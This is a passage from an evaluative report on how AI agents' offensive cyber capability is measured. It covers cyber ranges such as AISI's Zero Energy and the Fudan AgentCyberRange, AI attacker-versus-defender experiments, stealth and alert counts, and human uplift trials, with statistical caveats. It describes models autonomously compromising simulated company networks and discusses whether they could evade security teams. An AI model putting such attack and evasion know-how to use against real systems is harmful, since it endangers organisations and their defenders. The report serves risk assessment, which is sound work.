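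Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two networks from a firm that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. On one, with no defender, the attacker took 4 hours 11 minutes to win and compromised 11 of 13 machines. Against a defender based on the same model, it took 12 hours 9 minutes and compromised six. The defender had a thirty-minute head start, a map and the administrators' passwords. It changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found the new passwords in the logs. Against a defender based on a smaller model, the attacker did about as well as with no defender.

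On the other network, neither defender lost a machine. But the researchers stopped those runs after about five and seven hours, whereas without a defender the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions. It had compromised only 3 of 15 machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours, so some of the apparent protection may come from the shorter runs. The researchers ran each defended condition only once, and Alias Robotics, which did the study, makes the smaller model.

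Most ranges do not score how much noise the attacker makes. Liu and colleagues found that their agents repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy services meant to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs, but the scoring they describe has no deduction for this. In one of the defended tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the monitoring system registered 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, or about 130 a minute. If the alerts had come at a steady rate, a rule ending the run after 100 alerts would have stopped the attack in less than a minute.

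A penalty for alarms therefore changes scores a great deal, but it is a fair test of stealth only if the agent knows about it. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether the agent was unable to avoid setting off alarms or saw no reason to try. Instead of setting a penalty, they can report the number of alerts beside the score, so that readers can judge whether a real security team would have noticed the attack.

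### Internet access, budgets and repeated runs

Real attackers have internet access, so an agent tested without it may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. But an agent with access can look up the answers. On one commercial training network, an agent took 19 of 27 flags after finding published solutions online. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could confirm only 14 of the flags as the agent's own work and voided the run. Internet access could also let the agent reach real systems. Evaluators can compromise by letting the agent install standard tools while blocking the rest of the web.

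A cap on tokens, steps or time matters more on a range than on a short test because it cuts off the end of the attack, where the valuable targets usually are. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours per network. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens and 85 minutes on average. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 111 of the 120 minutes, so many of its runs probably hit the time limit.

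An agent's results on the same network can vary widely between runs. On a single attempt at the AgentCyberRange networks, GLM-5.1 compromised 17.1% of the targets and Claude Opus 4.7 compromised 12.2%. Averaged over three attempts, the order reversed, with GLM-5.1 at 11.4% and Opus 4.7 at 15.0%. (The Opus figures exclude 12 runs that stopped because the model refused.) Liu and colleagues also count a target as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, which raises GPT-5.5 from 31.7% to 43.9%. The average is a better guide to how an attacker with one chance would do, and the best-of-three figure is better for an attacker who can retry undetected.

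Evaluators need many runs to detect rare successes. If a model completes a range one time in five, three runs will all fail about 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten runs will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Three failures are therefore weak evidence that the model can't complete the range.

Evaluators do few runs because runs are expensive. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing 9 scaffolds with 10 models on all 40 networks, five times each, would take 18,000 runs. At up to 75 minutes and $15 per run, the full grid would take up to 937 days of machine time and cost up to $270,000. They ran a small part of it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems for authorised attack tests, also notes that networks with many machines are relatively expensive to build and maintain.

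### Steps, completion, time and cost

The simplest score counts the steps the attacker completed along the planted path or the machines it compromised. Because it credits partial progress, it can distinguish between weak models that never finish. Scoring only full completion is stricter and closer to what an attacker wants, but the score stays at zero until a model can do every step.

Two models can have the same average number of steps and be very different attackers. Suppose a range has 20 steps, each model gets ten runs, and every run costs $40:

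| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reached | 12 in all ten runs | 20 in five runs, 4 in the other five |
| Average steps | 12 | 12 |
| Full completions | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Cost per completed attack | no completions for $400 | $80 |

Model A always stops at the same place, which suggests it lacks one particular skill. A later version with that skill might finish nearly every time, so a completion rate of zero could be falsely reassuring. Model B has every skill the range requires but is unreliable. It is the more dangerous of the two today, because an attacker who can try three times has an 87.5% chance of at least one complete success, as long as the failures don't alert anyone.

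The average number of steps completed can also mislead because steps are not equally hard. If the first 12 steps would take a human expert 3 hours and the last 8 would take 15 hours, then Model A has completed 60% of the steps but only about 17% of the work. Weighting steps by expert time would correct for this, but it relies on the same uncertain human timings as the time horizons for short tasks.

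Singer and colleagues' results show how much the choice of score matters with real data. They ran Incalmo five times on each of the 40 networks and asked three questions:

- Did the attacker obtain at least one valuable asset in at least one run? It did in 37 networks (93%).
- Did it do so in every run? It did in 28 networks (70%).
- Did it obtain every asset, counting all five runs together? It did in 9 networks (23%).

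Even the last of these can overstate what a single attack achieves, since five runs that each steal a different fifth of the databases would count as a complete theft.

Time and cost add information that completion leaves out. In the defended company network above, the attacker won with and without the strong defender, but the defender tripled the time the attack took. On a real network, the extra eight hours might have been enough for someone to intervene. As with speed-up among people, only successful runs have a finishing time, so an average time is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

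### AgentCyberRange and CAIBench compared

The term "cyber range" covers tests that differ a great deal. CAIBench (October 2025) and AgentCyberRange (June 2026) both have range tests with published materials, but their designs have little in common:

| | AgentCyberRange networks | CAIBench range part |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 networks, 156 machines | 10 ranges, 14 challenges |
| Origin | Fudan University's own design | Mostly public practice machines |
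| Moving between machines | Required | Not among the listed techniques |
| Defences | Antivirus software and a simulated defender on some networks | None listed |
| Runs | Three, of up to 500 steps | One, of up to 200 interactions |
| Score | Share of targets compromised | Share of ranges solved |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe their range exercises as realistic attacks across several machines. The skills they list for the ten ranges are mostly guessing passwords, exploiting a website and gaining administrator rights, and a few exercises consist largely of examining files or recorded traffic. The range part is therefore closer to the short tests, with more stages in each exercise. Public practice machines also tend to have published solutions, which later spoiled a run for the same company. GPT-5 solved 60% of the ranges, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the company's own model each solved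 50%. With ten ranges and one attempt at each, the gap is probably a single range.

AgentCyberRange is much closer to the definition at the start of this section. To prove it controls a machine, the agent has to leave a file there, in some cases in a folder that only an administrator can write to, and a program checks for the file. Liu and colleagues describe a failure that a test on one machine could not have revealed. On one network, agents were supposed to break into the company's internal wiki, search it for passwords, and use them to read the source code of another program, which contained a further flaw. They got into the wiki but did not search it properly, so they never reached the later steps.

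The Fudan networks still leave out phishing, cloud accounts and Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* judges another test network, GOAD, the closest to a real company's Windows environment. Publishing a range lets other researchers repeat the tests and check the scoring, but it exposes the range to contamination. Singer and colleagues warn that this may happen to MHBench and propose keeping some future networks private.

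## What models have done on cyber ranges

At the start of 2026, no AI model had finished either of the two cyber ranges AISI was using. By December, two models had finished a much harder range in every completed run. Models clearly improved, but each result comes from about ten runs on networks with no active defenders, so judging the models' ability from these results takes some care.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

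The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with about 20 machines and weak security. The agent starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished about as often as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it 2 completions in 10 runs, and AISI gave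 the figure as 3 in 10 in May.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such systems run physical equipment, for example in factories and power plants. Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range made up of ordinary computers.

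In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can improve sharply without a new release. An evaluation of one version may therefore not apply to a later version with the same name.

### How much ten runs can show

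With so few runs, luck has a large effect on the score. A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples, calculates it from the observed success rate p and the number of runs n:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 runs, p is 0.3 and the interval runs from about 11% to 60%:

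| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. Together they finished The Last Ones nine times in twenty runs. If they were equally good, chance would split those nine successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The Last Ones scores are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, although the Cooling Tower result also favors the newer version.

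Even the low end of these intervals would worry a defender. An attacker with an 11% chance per run needs about nine runs on average to succeed once, which is practical if nobody notices the failures. The intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same network. How the model would do on a different network is a larger source of uncertainty, and more runs on the same network can't reduce it.

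### Why a larger token budget gets an agent further

On The Last Ones, models complete more steps with more tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still gaining at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. In The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the curve for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, flattens early, while those for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply past one million tokens.

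Part of the explanation is simply that a small budget ends a long attack before the late steps. The larger part is probably retrying, since an agent on a range, as on many short tasks, can usually tell whether a step has worked. Suppose that each try at a hard step costs 2 million tokens and that the tries are independent. The chance of getting past the step depends on the budget and on the chance of success per try:

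| Chance per try | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A model that lacks the skill entirely gains nothing from a larger token budget, so its curve is flat. A model that has just begun to acquire the skill does almost as badly at 10 million tokens but much better at 100 million. This would explain why newer models gain more from extra tokens, both on short tasks and on ranges. Curves can also flatten for models that have some chance of success, because a confused agent tends to repeat the same mistake, so its tries are not independent.

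There is less evidence at high token budgets. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens. Four other models had ten or fifteen runs up to that point and only five beyond it.

### Zero Energy

When AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones, it warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that both models had solved it.

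The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research parts, each with its own system of Windows accounts, so an intruder who controls the corporate computers does not automatically control the research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines blocks malicious programs.

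The agent had to obtain the stored form of the password for the main administrator account in the research part of the network. It started with a machine connected to the network and security tools, but no login details. AISI told it only the goal and gave it no internet access.

Zero Energy has no planted path. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the NCSC's review of the design had not found a complete route to the goal either. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Instead, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time they were able to complete a run:

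| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, excluding a twelfth that was ended by an unrelated infrastructure fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12. The 95% intervals are about 74–100% and 76–100%, so the success rates can't distinguish the two models. They did differ in time and cost, as GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much.

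Even for GPT-6.2 Astra, the better model, run times ranged from 5 hours 18 minutes to nearly 59 hours, and the fastest run cost about $50, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. The cost is an estimate based on OpenAI's public prices in November, and it leaves out the computers that host the range and the system that monitors the models. Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million cap that AISI uses for its hardest short tasks would have cut off at least half of the successful runs.

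GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, only about two months before GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, Sol might solve the range with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. Twelve failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. Still, luck can't plausibly explain the gap between no successes and an unbroken run of them.

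The way the models worked also surprised AISI, which had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and operating system internals. Because there was no planted path, the models could not have been guessing what the builders had in mind, which makes the behaviour more convincing.

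Of the range results, this one comes closest to showing that AI can produce new methods of attack, but it doesn't prove it. The models found routes that nobody had deliberately built into the network. To show that people could not have found them, AISI would need skilled human attackers to try the same network and fail.

### What made the test easier or harder

The most awkward limit is an error in the range's router set-up, which let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords. AISI describes this as an unintended start from a position of assumed compromise (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore evidence about extending access inside a network, and provides almost no evidence about getting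 in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway, so the error alone didn't make the range easy. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test agents from both an outside and an inside start.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. Intruders often steal such secrets to reach an administrator's account, so turning off Credential Guard may have removed a real obstacle. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although many real companies are further behind.

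Other differences could push the result either way. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on for managing accounts and for security. It also had no real users for an attacker to trick, and none of the neglected old systems that intruders look for. A real network may be harder to attack because of its cloud defences or easier because of its users and old systems, and Zero Energy can't show which.

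AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. The test ended when the agent obtained the administrator's password data, and AISI did not check whether the models could then steal files or damage systems.

The test may also have understated the models' abilities. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*) and suspects from the models' novel behaviour that they can do more than it has reported.

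The result is a reasonable floor for what the models can do on this network, since extra help is unlikely to make them worse. It is a less reliable floor for what they could do to a well-run company, because the router error and the missing protections made the task easier than AISI had intended. Establishing a floor for real attacks would require a test without those advantages.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Infobae reports that AISI worries models may become too capable for new ranges before their builders finish them. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models.

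### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He called the result a significant step up but did not treat it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also saw no evidence in the result that a model could evade a capable security team.

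Haigh was less reassuring about ordinary organisations. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. These positions are consistent, because a range can be easier to attack than a bank with a large security team and harder to attack than a firm that hasn't updated its servers for a year.

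The NCSC's estimate is a judgement, because nobody has run the Astra models against a representative sample of British companies. Haigh advised organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date and to review it. He expects models with comparable abilities to become openly downloadable during 2027. His advice on defence, such as removing unnecessary internet access and fixing flaws within hours, is mostly familiar, but he argued that the urgency is new.

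### Lower scores on the Fudan ranges

The AgentCyberRange results from June 2026 look much less alarming. On the company networks, GPT-5.5 scored 31.7%, the highest of the six AI systems that Liu and colleagues tested.

A separate part of the benchmark covers breaking into web applications, a common way into a network. It has 110 flaws in 15 real applications, and an agent given only an application's address has to find and exploit as many as it can. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints.

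An agent that misses most of a system's flaws can still be a threat to it, because an intruder needs only one usable flaw. The applications have about seven flaws each, so the chance of getting in may be higher than 16.1%. If an agent had an independent 16.1% chance of finding each of seven flaws, it would find at least one about 71% of the time. The real figure could be well below that, because some applications are harder than others and many flaws don't give control of a machine.

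The agents also found flaws that the researchers had not included in the benchmark. One was a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

Differences between models are only one possible cause of the gap between these scores and AISI's. GPT-5.5 started inside the network on The Last Ones but had to get in from outside on the Fudan ranges. The time limit on the Fudan runs could also greatly lower newer models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so with a two-hour limit it would have scored 0 of 12 instead of 12 of 12.

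### Would defenders have stopped them?

The main objection to all of these results is that real networks have people watching them. AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alerts, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned to add monitoring, security software on the machines and real-time response. Zero Energy had the security software, but no human or AI team responded to attacks.

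A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. An attack that takes h hours then succeeds undisturbed with probability 0.9^h:

- GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5.3 hours, would have a 57% chance.
- A run at its median of 15.4 hours would have a 20% chance.
- A run at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would have a 1% chance.

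The two models were equally successful on the undefended range, but the faster one would be far more dangerous against this hypothetical team of defenders. The calculation assumes that both are equally easy to detect. A fast agent might produce more detectable activity per hour, and an agent told to stay hidden would probably be slower. The models in AISI's tests had little reason to avoid detection.

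One reply to the objection is that many organisations have no such team, or have one that reads its alerts the next morning, so an undefended range is a reasonable approximation for them. The NCSC expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, but Diario TI reports that Haigh warned detection helps only if the defenders react in time. A median run that started at six in the evening would finish at about half past nine the next morning.

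Another reply is that AI attackers have already beaten active defenders in tests. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker won on one defended network and took no machines on another, but each defender had only one run, so the results don't show how often a defence holds. The attacker was based on Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones. A defender that held off that model might not hold off GPT-6.2 Astra, but the defender could also run on a stronger model.

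The best evidence for the objection is that GPT-6 Astra was essentially no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at stealth, the only area of Irregular's single-skill tasks where this was the case. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, since Irregular tested individual products and AISI tested a network with several protections missing, but it suggests that "hardened" is not a single standard.

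Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is some evidence that scores overstate the immediate danger. AISI, quoted by Mathur, lists several barriers between a test result and a real attack: safeguards and monitoring on the models, the need to gain initial access, and the need to avoid or outpace a security team. The absence of a catastrophe can't show which of these barriers prevented one. If it was mainly the safeguards, the protection would not carry over to a model of similar ability that anyone can download and modify.

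## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

AISI ran the models on Zero Energy by themselves and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. To measure that, researchers give some volunteers access to AI, set everyone the same attack and compare the results. Volunteers who chose to use AI might already be more skilled or determined than the others, so a randomised trial assigns access by chance. A large difference between the groups then probably comes from the AI.

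### RAND's trial with chatbots

The most direct test of this kind is the trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned it to measure how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert researchers. The trial had 157 participants. Half could use chatbots running leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

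The researchers distinguished novices from technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The three attack chains differed in difficulty, and each was a series of questions that led participants through a whole attack. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size.

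AI helped novices most with the first questions in the chains, so the gain was mainly in getting started ("onboarding" uplift). This was fairly reassuring while the later steps stayed hard, because an attacker who stalls after the first steps does little damage.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused by a model. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, or about a fifth of everyone with AI. The trial therefore measured what people could get from AI products with their safeguards on. It can't show how much better they would have done without refusals, because refusals were not randomly assigned. The people who got the most refusals may have asked for the most help.

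Refusals may also hold back beginners more than others. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who could use an AI assistant in a 24-hour university hacking contest. Of the errors caused by safeguards, 91% were in the chat logs of people with little experience of using AI for security problems. One participant had simply asked for a target's social security number. Agents that attempted the same challenges on their own did not have this problem. If RAND's novices were also worse at phrasing requests, refusals would have lowered their measured uplift more than the technical participants'.

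### What a trial of this size can miss

With 157 people divided by skill and by access to AI, each group would have about 40 members if the two skill levels were equally common. Suppose that 30% of 40 novices finish a chain without AI and 48% of another 40 finish it with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The square root is about 0.107, so the interval is 18 ± 21 points, or from about −3 to +39. The invented result is compatible with AI slightly lowering the completion rate and also with AI more than doubling it. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI has no effect.

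A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If AI raised the completion rate from 30% to 48%, a trial with 40 people per group would find a significant difference about 39% of the time. Reaching the common target of 80% would take about 112 people per group, or nearly 450 in total for a trial with two skill levels. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% with the same power would take almost 1,400 per group. RAND's trial therefore had very little chance of confirming a 5-point uplift among technical participants, even if it was real.

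Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. In the invented trial, only an observed difference of about 21 points or more would be significant, so if the true uplift is 18 points, every significant result overstates it. Running many comparisons also makes false positives more likely. Three chains and two skill levels give six comparisons, and if AI had no effect, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one looked significant (1 − 0.95⁶, treating them as independent).

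The trial is even less informative about whether novices gain more than technical participants. The two uplift estimates differ by 13 points. If each had a margin of error of 21 points, the margin for the difference would be about 30 points, so the interval would run from −17 to +43. RAND calls the result limited evidence that novices gain more, which may still overstate its strength.

Recruiting more people would help, but it is difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable "red teams", their term for the units in the experiment. These were divided among four subject areas and three experimental conditions. If the split was even, each combination of subject area and condition had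 about 44 red teams, hardly more than each group in the invented example.

More participants wouldn't have helped much with RAND's harder chains because the chains were too difficult. If nearly everyone fails, the measured uplift is close to zero even if AI helped people complete some of the steps. Scoring each step separately captures some of that help, which is how Aguirre and colleagues could see the gains on the early questions.

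### Timing only the people who finish

Aguirre and colleagues also compared completion times. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison includes only people who finished, and AI can change who finishes, so a larger trial would have the same distortion.

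Suppose that each group has 100 people and an eight-hour limit, and that 20 people in each group are strong enough to finish without help. AI halves the time these people need and also lets 20 weaker people finish slowly:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong participants | 20 finish in 2 hours | 20 finish in 1 hour |
| Weaker participants | none finish | 20 finish in 5 hours |
| Average time of those who finish | 2 hours | 3 hours |
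| Average time, counting 8 hours for those who don't | 6.8 hours | 6.0 hours |

In this example, the finishers in the AI group look slower even though AI harmed nobody's performance. The error can also go the other way. If wrong advice or refusals make slower participants give up, only the faster ones are timed, and AI appears to save more time than it does. RAND's ratios could therefore be too low or too high.

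Counting the full eight hours for everyone who fails, as in the last row, keeps the randomised groups intact. Researchers can also report the share of each group that finished by the end of each hour. Both methods would show little on RAND's harder chains, since hardly anyone finished them.

### RAND's retest with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get around frozen programs.

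Despite the retest, RAND's trial is still evidence that chatbots in 2025 added little to what people without expert skills could do. But it is no reassurance about 2026, because products that anyone could buy a few months later could solve some of the challenges that defeated nearly all of the participants.

The two studies answer different questions, so their results can't simply be subtracted from each other:

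| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with chatbots | Agents, with researchers supervising |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Comparison | Similar people without AI | No group of people without AI |
| Result | Mostly insignificant uplift | Every challenge solved |

No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer from how little they did themselves that the challenges are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. The inference seems reasonable, but a beginner still has to install the software, notice when a program has frozen and keep going. The researchers acknowledge that installation may put some people off, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it.

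Neither study included anyone defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need active defenders because agents now beat the simpler settings. They also saw one model build on progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a warning about real systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also means that at least one run cost less because of the run before it. Giving every agent a fresh copy of the target would prevent this carryover.

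The study by Tang and colleagues helps separate the effect of using agents from that of using newer models, which RAND's two studies can't do. They gave four agent systems the same 17 newly written challenges as the participants, and the same three Claude models that participants could use through the assistant. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, took roughly four hours and less than $100 to score 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

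This is good evidence that acting alone was an advantage even for models from 2025, but only 41 of the 95 contestants joined the study, so some of the teams that the agent beat may not have used the assistant. The 4,900 points were also the best result from twelve combinations. The same agent system scored only 1,100 with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, so the quality of the model mattered too. Acting alone and better models probably both contributed to RAND's later result.

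The chat logs show how people can be a bottleneck, adding delay and hardly any judgement. Contestants mostly pasted in a challenge and asked the assistant to solve it, although many had told the researchers beforehand that they would work with it step by step. When the assistant suggested a command, the typical contestant replied with the output 23 seconds later, and contestants rejected less than 1% of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and found that the best teams did contribute, by telling the model what they suspected and what they had already observed.

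A biology trial also suggests that results go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 trial in which AI had not helped beginners with laboratory work. They found from the transcripts that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the lack of hands-on experience, which many people had blamed and a chatbot can't supply, was not the only problem. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Human trials take months to run and publish, so people can often use better models by the time the results are out.

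### Hack The Box's competition data

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, published a much larger comparison. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges that the company held in November 2025. Some teams competed with AI agents under human supervision and others entered as human-only. The report compares the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

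Of the AI-assisted teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, against 441 (46%) of the human-only teams. The difference is about 26 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 35. Chance is not a plausible explanation for it, but self-selection is, because teams chose whether to bring agents. Those able to connect an agent to the contest and supervise it may have been better prepared than the average entrant. This bias could be partly offset if some of the "human-only" teams quietly asked a chatbot for help.

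The company also compared teams at different places in the ranking. A solve rate is the share of teams that solved a challenge, and the speed-up counts only teams that solved it:

| Teams | Solve rate with AI ÷ without | Speed-up with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Among higher-ranked teams, AI's advantage in solving challenges is smaller and its advantage in speed is larger. The advantage in solving shrinks partly because stronger teams have less room to improve. If good human teams already solve 60% of the challenges, AI-assisted teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, which left no room for AI to add solutions at the top, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

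The 3.2 also depends on the company's method of averaging the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of influence to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose that 40% of AI-assisted teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 2% and 0.2% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 10, so their average is 6, although the AI-assisted teams would solve only about twice as many challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one NeuroGrid challenge, the company's figures are 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

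Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all solving teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes them as marginally slower on average. The results probably differ because the company used the median, the middle value, which a few very slow solutions hardly affect. For example, a team that solves four challenges in an hour each and a fifth in twenty hours has a median time of one hour and an average of almost five. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

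Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells training for both people and AI agents, and it recommends that companies adopt AI, train their staff to direct it and keep their best people. This interest may well have influenced which of several possible ratios it put on the front page, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

Hack The Box was more cautious in its follow-up, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, which covers a 2026 contest for business security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an account for an AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. The company notes that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. Strong teams may take up new tools first. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, although people may have submitted others that AI had helped them find.

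### Whether novices or experts gain more

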